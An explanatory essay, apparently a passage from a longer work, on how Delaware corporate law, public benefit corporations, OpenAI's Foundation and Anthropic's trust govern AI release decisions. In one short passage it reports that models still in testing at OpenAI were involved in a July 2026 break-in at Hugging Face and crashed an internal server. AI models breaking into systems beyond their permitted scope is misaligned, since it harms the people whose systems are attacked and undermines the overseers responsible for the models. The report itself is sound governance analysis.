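Courts review most decisions much more leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who are informed and free of conflicts decided properly, and they do not ask whether the decision was wise. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, applied the rule in April 2026 to a family company's decision to dismiss its chief executive. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* summarises the conditions as good faith and a rational business purpose. Directors with a personal stake lose this protection and may have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company.

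The rule gives directors plenty of room to choose safety. Suppose the developer's new model can help an untrained person break into hospital computers. The board delays the release by three months, and the company's value falls from $1 trillion to $980 billion. The directors record in the minutes that an attack on a hospital would bring lawsuits, drive away corporate customers and provoke harsher legislation. A court would almost certainly leave this decision alone, even if it thought they had overestimated the danger. Chandler cited charitable donations and higher wages as examples of spending that judges will not question if directors rationally believe it helps stockholders in the end.

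The directors would be less protected legally if the minutes recorded that the delay would never benefit the company and that they had chosen it purely for humanity's sake. They would also have less freedom if a buyer offered a very high price for the whole company, as Musk did with Twitter.

But the rule allows directors to protect outsiders without requiring them to, so it would equally protect a board that released the model immediately because it feared losing customers to a competitor.

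### Harm to stockholders' other investments

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to turn this permission into a duty. Most people who own shares in Meta also own shares in many other companies, usually through a pension or index fund. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should therefore consider how the company affected the rest of the economy. He pointed to internal research linking Instagram to poor mental health among teenagers, and to the $44 billion that Meta spent on buying back its own shares in 2021, compared with $5 billion on safety.

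Suppose a pension fund owns 1 per cent of an AI developer and 1 per cent of every company that runs hospitals. Releasing a model early would add $10 billion to the developer's value and cost the hospital companies $30 billion. The fund would gain $100 million on one holding and lose $300 million on the other, so it would rather the developer waited. If the developer's directors owed their duty to the fund as a diversified investor, they would have to take the hospital companies' losses into account.

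Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders only as investors in the company they direct. He found that Delaware's courts had long assumed this without needing to say it. Under this rule, the directors in the example need not count the fund's $300 million loss.

He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work well. A fund that owns shares in several competing companies does best if they all produce less and charge more, which is bad for customers. The same would be true of a fund with stakes in every leading AI developer. The rule would also leave out most of the people at risk, because funds hold no stake in patients or in the many American hospitals that are non-profits without shares.

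But Laster rejected McRitchie's claim that directors must ignore society. He thought directors can and should consider effects on the economy and society when they judge what will make the company valuable in the long run, because a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable.

### No profit from knowing law-breaking

Delaware law sets two limits on how far directors may harm outsiders. The clearer one is that directors may not knowingly break the law, even if the company would profit.

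Some economically minded scholars have argued the opposite. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who also described fiduciary duties as default contract terms, wrote in 1982 that managers not only may but should violate economic regulations when it is profitable, treating the fine as a business expense. Laster answered that the argument might pass in an economics course but "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law." A fiduciary who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it.

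Suppose a statute requires developers to warn hospitals 90 days before releasing a model that can break into their systems, and sets a $1 million fine for failing to do so. Releasing the model immediately would earn an extra $40 million. A board that chose to release it immediately and pay the fine would leave the company $39 million better off, but would still have breached its duty of loyalty.

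This rule helps only if a statute requires the warning, because otherwise the directors break no law by withholding it. The people who could sue the directors also have little reason to, since they are stockholders who have just gained $39 million.

Laster thought it would be a mistake to ask state corporate law for much more, because companies can choose where to incorporate. If Delaware tried to regulate pollution for the whole country through directors' duties, companies that disliked the rules would reincorporate in another state. The same would happen with AI safety. A legislator who wants to protect hospitals should therefore put the rule in a statute that applies to any developer doing business in the state, and Delaware's ban on knowing law-breaking will reinforce it.

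### Overseeing the risks that matter most

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The claim can be that the board failed to set up any system for learning about a serious problem, or that it had such a system but chose to ignore the warnings.

The duty had little practical force until the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream company Blue Bell. Its products spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The court let the case proceed, although Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the usual warning that such a claim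 is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". According to JD Supra's reading of the opinion, a court may infer a breach when regular board reports omit a business-critical compliance issue, especially one involving public safety.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 Max aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the case to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) notes that even the independent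 directors, who did not work for the company, risked personal liability.

A board cannot satisfy the duty by waiting for executives to report problems. In a case about the drug company Teligent, the court held that a reporting system falls below the required minimum if managers decide whether and when to report on compliance, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. But the court dismissed the claim that Teligent's directors had ignored warnings from the Food and Drug Administration, because the directors had apparently not been told enough to understand them. Directors who know little are thus exposed to claims that their reporting system is inadequate, but partly protected from claims that they ignored warnings.

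Winning at trial is harder, because directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) defines this as being "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignoring red flags. Blue Bell's was the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). When the hearing ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about the reporting system had raised the court's eyebrows. In August, the law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote that the Court of Chancery had reaffirmed that liability depends on bad faith, not a bad outcome. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) adds that liability is rare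 where board committees receive reports on the most important risks, respond to them and keep records.

### An oversight claim over AI safety

Suppose the developer releases its model, intruders use it to shut down a hospital, and customers cancel their contracts in response. A stockholder who sued the directors over this would have to establish four things.

1. Safety was central to the business. This should be easy against a company that sells little except AI models and has told the world how dangerous they could be. It would be harder against Alphabet, which also runs a search engine and sells advertising.

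2. The board had no real system for learning about dangerous capabilities, or knew of a specific danger and did nothing. Two years of minutes that never mention safety tests would support the claim. So would a memo telling directors what the model could do to hospitals, followed by a vote to release it without any questions.

3. The directors acted in bad faith. It is not enough that they misjudged the risk, or that a better board would have asked for another test.

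4. The company itself suffered a loss, such as fines, legal costs or cancelled contracts.

A court might also ask which law the company had broken. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' systems. The directors had monitored cybersecurity poorly, but they had not let the company violate any law, and criminals had caused the harm. The developer's directors would make the same argument about the hospital. Their position would be weaker if a statute already covered the risk. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a board that never checked whether the company followed its own framework would look more like Blue Bell's.

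Any money from a successful claim goes to the company, because the stockholder is suing on its behalf. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families had to bring separate claims. If the developer lost $200 million in contracts and the hospital lost $80 million, the directors might owe the developer up to $200 million, while the hospital would get nothing.

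The oversight duty is therefore a poor way to compensate outsiders, but it may still help protect them. It gives directors a personal reason to set up a safety committee and insist on seeing test results before a release. But the committee does not have to act on those results as the hospital would like. If it reads the results, discusses them seriously and approves the release anyway, a court will very probably find that it did its job.

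### How the public benefit corporation changes the rules

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations* in the online casebook H2O. Ordinary corporate law still applies to a PBC except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sections change it, so its directors must also oversee central risks and may not knowingly break the law.

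Section 362 requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, also called its charter. A benefit is a positive effect, or a reduced negative one, on at least one category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The listed examples include artistic and technological effects. A company could satisfy the section by supporting local theatre or by reducing the risk that its products pose to hospitals, and the law does not rank these purposes.

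Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite this purpose either to delay a model, by relying on "responsible", or to release it, by relying on "development".

Section 365(a) requires directors, in managing the company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The hospital is clearly among those materially affected, whatever purpose the company has chosen. This improves on ordinary corporate law, under which directors may consider the hospital only as a means to the company's own success. But the section does not say how much weight each interest should get, or what to do when they conflict.

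**The test for a breach.** Under section 365(b), directors who make a decision that affects the balance satisfy their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because a decision that most people think foolish would still pass if one sensible person might have approved it.

Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Directors must weigh the hospital's interests, but the hospital is not a beneficiary and cannot sue them for weighing those interests badly. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

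Under section 365(c) of Delaware's corporate law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances stockholders' returns against public safety. A director with $500 million in stock can vote to release the model and still count as disinterested. If a director without a conflict fails to balance properly, that failure is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of two other sections of Delaware law, unless the charter says otherwise. One of those sections lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. In a company that has done so, directors without a conflict who neglect the balance will normally pay no damages.

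Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring them and assesses the company's success. The report must include objective facts, but only those based on the board's chosen standards. The charter may require more frequent reports, publication or certification by an outside body, but the section does not. A developer could therefore release several models between two reports and never show either report to the hospital.

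Latsonas wrote in August 2026 that Delaware's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, found very little public litigation over a company's purpose.

### Whether the balance constrains anyone

Defenders of the PBC value the freedom it gives directors. An ordinary board that wants to protect the public has to explain how doing so will eventually benefit stockholders. A PBC's board can openly accept a loss to stockholders, and it can turn down a high bid from a buyer it thinks will be careless. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has moved some way toward this view. In 2015 he told reformers who wanted to protect workers and the environment that regulation would work better than corporate law. By 2021 he thought companies were using their power to weaken regulation, and he called for much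 wider use of PBCs.

Critics reply that allowing directors to balance every interest does not require them to do anything in particular. The Harvard chapter reports that scholars doubt the statutes can hold directors to account if they sacrifice the interests of the people the company affects, because outsiders cannot sue and courts defer to the board. Some consider the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already lets ordinary directors take outsiders into account. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the non-profit that owns most of Patagonia, a well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", because boards have wide discretion over both the business and their reports on it.

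The hospital example supports much of the criticism. A PBC board that reads the test results, discusses the hospitals for an hour and releases the model that afternoon has probably met the balancing requirement, and so has a board that reads the same results and waits 90 days. The requirement therefore has not helped either board decide. A board would violate it by never asking who might get hurt, because directors who know nothing about the people affected are not informed and have not balanced anything. A director would also violate it by voting for release because her other company had a contract that depended on it. These limits are useful, but the ordinary duties of care and loyalty already come close to imposing them.

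The charge of redundancy goes a little too far, though. The form of the duty makes little difference to an ordinary release decision, but it could matter a great deal in a takeover, or when protecting the public would cost stockholders money they would never get back. A frontier developer's choices may matter most in those situations.

Anthropic's prospectus has revived the dispute because the few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also worried about who would judge the benefit, describing a "Silicon Valley bubble where they really think that what they're doing" is good for humanity. A board that thinks this way could sincerely believe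 that releasing the model was best for hospitals and pass every test in section 365.

Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley was somewhat more hopeful, expecting that "we are going to get a lot more information", partly because a listed company wants investors to trust it. But investors will mostly ask about risks to the company, and some risks to hospitals will not be risks to the company.

To answer the critics, a developer could write a stricter duty into its charter. Section 365(c) allows the charter to treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. In the Meta case, Laster described other ways of changing directors' duties, including a clause that limits the company's purpose. Such a clause could impose the 90-day wait that gives hospitals time to prepare. A stockholder could then ask a court to declare a premature release void, though an order blocking the release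 in advance would protect hospitals better. The board and stockholders could also agree to remove the clause later.

### Protections that stockholders have and the public lacks

Directors' duties work tolerably well for stockholders partly because stockholders have other protections. The public has none of these, so the corporate model is a misleading guide for drafting a duty to the public.

Stockholders own what is left after a company meets its other obligations, so directors serve them by making the company more valuable. A member of the public, such as a hospital, gets no share of the gain from a release and may suffer much of the harm. Stockholders also don't bear the full cost of a disaster, because they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a release would earn $2 billion but carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The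 expected damage is $10 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the release is bad for society. But the stockholders' expected loss is only 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Directors who served them perfectly would release the model, because stockholders would come out $1 billion ahead on average.

Stockholders also share a measurable goal. They may disagree about timing or risk, but nearly all want the company to be worth more, and a listed company's share price is a rough daily measure of success. The public has no such shared goal for AI, and nobody has a comparable figure for the benefit of humanity.

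Stockholders can vote to replace directors who disappoint them, though this protection varies. At Meta, the other stockholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company with 13.6 per cent of its equity, but they knew this when they bought their shares. The hospital, by contrast, never chose the developer and cannot vote for its directors.

Finally, a stockholder who dislikes the directors' decisions can sell her shares. The hospital can cancel its subscription, but this does not protect it from intruders who use the model.

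Selling shares can even work against the public. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory the Harvard chapter builds on, imagine a bidder who plans to raise profits by making a clean company dirty. A stockholder may prefer the company to stay clean, but she knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she accepts the offer. If enough stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt the dirty strategy first.

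Courts can safely defer to directors when the people relying on them can vote, sell their shares and check the share price. Section 365 gives directors almost the same deference on decisions about people who can do none of these things. A legislature or founder who keeps that deference needs another way to protect those people. The most direct way is to let a body committed to the public purpose choose the directors, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do.

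## Putting trustees of a public mission in control

Mission directors are appointed to a company's board by a body bound to the company's public purpose, so investors cannot vote them out for protecting the public at investors' expense. This addresses the main weakness of the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests but answer only to stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission directors. A non-profit chooses OpenAI's whole board, and a trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors.

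### OpenAI's original board

The directors of OpenAI's original non-profit owed their duty to its mission and chose their own successors. They kept control when OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and their returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first investors. The non-profit would keep anything beyond the cap. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

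These directors had more legal freedom than any later board at OpenAI or Anthropic. They could delay a product, refuse a merger or dismiss the chief executive without having to show that investors would benefit.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board fairly clearly had the legal right to do so. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who left with him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and might not have survived his departure. Four days after the dismissal Altman was set to return, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Only one of the four directors who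 voted to remove him kept a seat.

A trustee who dismisses the manager of an apartment building still has the building, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the employees who accounted for most of the company's value could have left by the following week.

People still disagree about why the board acted. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors believed, at least in part, that the company's safety mission demanded it. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that trust had broken down and that AI safety was not the reason. If the review is right, the episode is poor evidence about whether mission directors will give up profit for safety. It is better evidence of what employees can do, since they reversed the board's decision without any formal power over it.

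### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI later tried to loosen the non-profit's control. According to the law professor Ellen Aprill, its first plan would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out charitable grants, with little say over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they agreed not to object to a revised plan. That plan turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, removed the cap on investors' returns, and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake that the campaign Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the first proposal.

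Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation keeps control of the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove every director. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or most of its assets and, with limited exceptions, to create other shares that can vote for directors.

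The most unusual terms concern safety. Besides requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, the memorandum gives a power of its own to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board:

- The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.
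- Its chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

In the hospital example, the committee could hold the model back for 90 days even if it had passed every internal test. The company's directors could not lawfully argue that the delay would cost stockholders $20 billion.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As company directors, they must balance investors' returns against other interests on most questions, such as prices or hiring. As Foundation directors, they must also judge whether they themselves deserve to keep their seats on the company's board. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's own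 chief compliance officer helps to provide. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Both states therefore asked for more separation between the two boards within a year. California wanted at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice wanted the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

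The disclosure terms are stronger than anything in Delaware's corporate law. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation reports every two years and only to its stockholders. Senior managers must be available to the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The office can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a proposed change of control or mission.

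### How the terms have worked

The best evidence so far is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This record is better than most critics would have predicted, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

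The models responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were still in testing, so a power to halt releases didn't help. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have intervened if it had known enough. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

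The committee may be too small for the job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though the Foundation has hired people to make grants. The problem is more a lack of will than a legal limit, because the memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

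The campaign also criticised two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, because each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which directors count as independent.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has tested frontier models for the US government. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

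Christiano's arrival gives the Foundation a second director who is not on the company's board, which is what Delaware asked for. California's wording is less clear. If "current" means someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors who sit on both boards should have left the company's board by late October 2026. His appointment does not change how many of the other directors sit on both boards.

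Christiano is still the sort of person the structure needs. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A director with his expertise can read a test report without relying on the company's summary. But he is one member of a part-time committee, and he has kept a government job in which he must recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

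### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, but its founders did not think this legal form was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against public benefit when the stakes were highest.

In 2023 Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a body of five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. They would choose a majority by May 2027, or sooner if the company raised enough money.

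The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is to help ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. This is a weaker instruction than the one OpenAI's directors have on safety, because Anthropic must also weigh stockholders' returns. The directors whom the trustees elect owe the same duties as every other Anthropic director, so they would have to weigh the $20 billion before voting to delay the hospital model.

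The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. They hold no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). In January, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined them. By October he was no longer among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed, and the fifth seat was empty. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

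Two of the 2023 rules drew early criticism. One allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, although the trustees could also agree changes with the company's board or its stockholders. Anthropic called this a failsafe, needed because the trust was an experiment. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not tell how easily investors could override the trustees.

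Under the other rule, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, only the company they were supposed to oversee and the investors whose pressure they were supposed to resist could take them to court. OpenAI's Foundation is a charity and answers to attorneys general, but Anthropic's trust has no such outside supervisor.

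### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus it filed in October, the trust and its Class T share remain, with no expiry date, but the company adds new classes of stock. The most important is Class F, a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

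The seven founders own roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic between them, based on Lichtenberg's report that each has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained members for 90 days.

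Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which can vote only on certain matters. Overruling the trust seems to be one of them, because Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes these arrangements in almost the same words as the October version.

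| | 2023 | After the public offering |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Rising to three of five | Four of seven |
| Who elects the others | Stockholders, with one seat for the preferred investors by 2026 | Stockholders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes held by the founders |
| Who can change the trust against the trustees' wishes | A large supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together |
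| Chance for outside investors to prevail alone | Possible in principle | None on ordinary votes, since they hold at most 49.9 per cent |

The public offering has made the trustees much safer from investors. The people who can now overrule them work at the company, own its stock and, in the founders' case, run it. This may be an improvement, since the founders set up the trust and presumably believe in it. But if the trustees need to stop the founders from doing something reckless, they will rely on the employees to take their side.

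The trust also has less control over the board than its four of seven seats might imply. Its directors can outvote the other three only if all four agree. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the offering, the trust had filled only three of its seats because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had therefore lacked a majority for more than four months. A founder who copies this design should set a deadline for filling vacancies and, if the trustees miss it, suspend the chief executive's casting vote until they fill the seat.

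### The two designs side by side

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The sitting directors | The sitting trustees |
| What it controls | Appointment and removal of every company director, and a committee that can halt a release | Election and removal of four of seven directors, and advance notice of certain transactions |
| What its members serve | The non-profit, its mission and its public beneficiaries | The purpose of balancing profit and public benefit responsibly |
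| Who can override it | Nobody by a stockholder vote | The founders and employees together |
| What it must disclose | The company publishes an annual report on the mission and meets the California Attorney General | The trust itself has no duty to publish, though the company now reports to investors |

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which republishes a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Details in loops's post suggest it would do so indirectly. For example, Anthropic has to warn the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to object, and could replace any who refused. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

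OpenAI's committee can act faster in that situation because it doesn't need a majority on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent because none of them sits on the board they supervise or owns shares. A drafter could combine these advantages by giving a veto over releases to a body whose members hold no board seats or equity, and by providing funding for that body to have a full-time staff.

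Both companies also leave too much unpublished. OpenAI has not released the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. By early October, Anthropic had not published its trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust chooses directors.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, think both designs carry the risk that trustees who answer to nobody will do too much, and that most critics have missed it. Fried and Reiter have found only one earlier company, an ice cream maker, that let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors.

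Ben & Jerry's was famous for its progressive politics when Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought it in 2000. By then its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary an unusual eleven-member board, with two seats for Unilever and nine for independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board oversaw charitable giving, the "social mission" and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity.

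This worked for about twenty years, at least in public. The independent directors backed ice cream flavours for political causes. According to the board, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Quarrels were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but outsiders heard little about this.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. The board wanted sales in those territories to end. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the territories while continuing elsewhere. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive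 also promised to stay in Israel by other means. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised counter-boycotts, and the two sides went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, so the directors' attempt to end those sales had the opposite effect. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company, and that December Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and introduced term limits.

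Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business in early 2022 also lowered its share price, so the licence dispute cannot explain the whole loss. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

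### Why trustees might do too much

The argument is about incentives. A company can reward directors for a higher share price, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay them for it. If investors also cannot remove them, the structure has no way to correct directors who misjudge what the mission requires, whether they are too timid or too rash.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board risked wiping out the investors, Altman returned with his position intact, and some of the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left to start possible competitors. This is a weaker example than Ben & Jerry's because it depends on the board having acted for safety reasons, which the independent reviewers denied. The researchers might also have left anyway.

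They contrast OpenAI and Anthropic with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which also have outside investors and a controlling body with a mission. The trust that controls Hershey supports a school for children in need, and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk funds scientific research and other causes. Both rely on the company's dividends, so what is good for investors is usually good for the mission. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have missions that could conflict with profit, but they have no outside investors to object. OpenAI and Anthropic have outside investors who want a return, and a separate body decides how much of that return to give up for the mission.

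This helps to explain why Anthropic wanted a failsafe, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". It limits how much damage the trustees can do to investors. It also makes them less able to protect the public, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, because trustees whom others can overrule will hesitate to make expensive decisions. Their paper dates from May 2026, when stockholders still controlled the switch. Public investors have since bought shares knowing that they could not use it by themselves.

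Fried also doubts that OpenAI's terms are permanent. He told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made a public offering difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Narrowing the trustees' powers may be a better answer than a switch. Ben & Jerry's tried this, but "social mission" and "integrity" were loose enough to cover a dispute over foreign policy. Fried and Reiter think the board went beyond its powers, since the founding documents called the mission nonpartisan and listed priorities such as sustainability and philanthropy. OpenAI's phrase "safety and security" has a similar problem as long as nobody outside knows what it covers. If a trustee's only special power were to delay a release for up to 90 days after a test shows a specified danger, she could cost investors something like the $20 billion in the earlier example, but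 not the whole company.

Fried and Reiter also point out that if one developer's trustees hold back a dangerous model, a competitor without trustees can sell its own. If the competitor releases an equally capable model a week later, the hospital has gained one week to prepare and the cautious developer has lost its customers. Only a law that binds every developer can give the hospital the full 90 days.

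### Why trustees might yield

The more common criticism is that trustees will do too little. *Amoral Drift*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, concludes that a slide towards profit may be inevitable even in companies designed to resist it. It mainly blames employees paid in stock, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An employee with $5 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delay takes the company's value from $1 trillion to $980 billion. A trustee without shares loses nothing, but she needs that employee to come to work. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote, and the prospectus gives them a role that *Amoral Drift* would probably have advised against.

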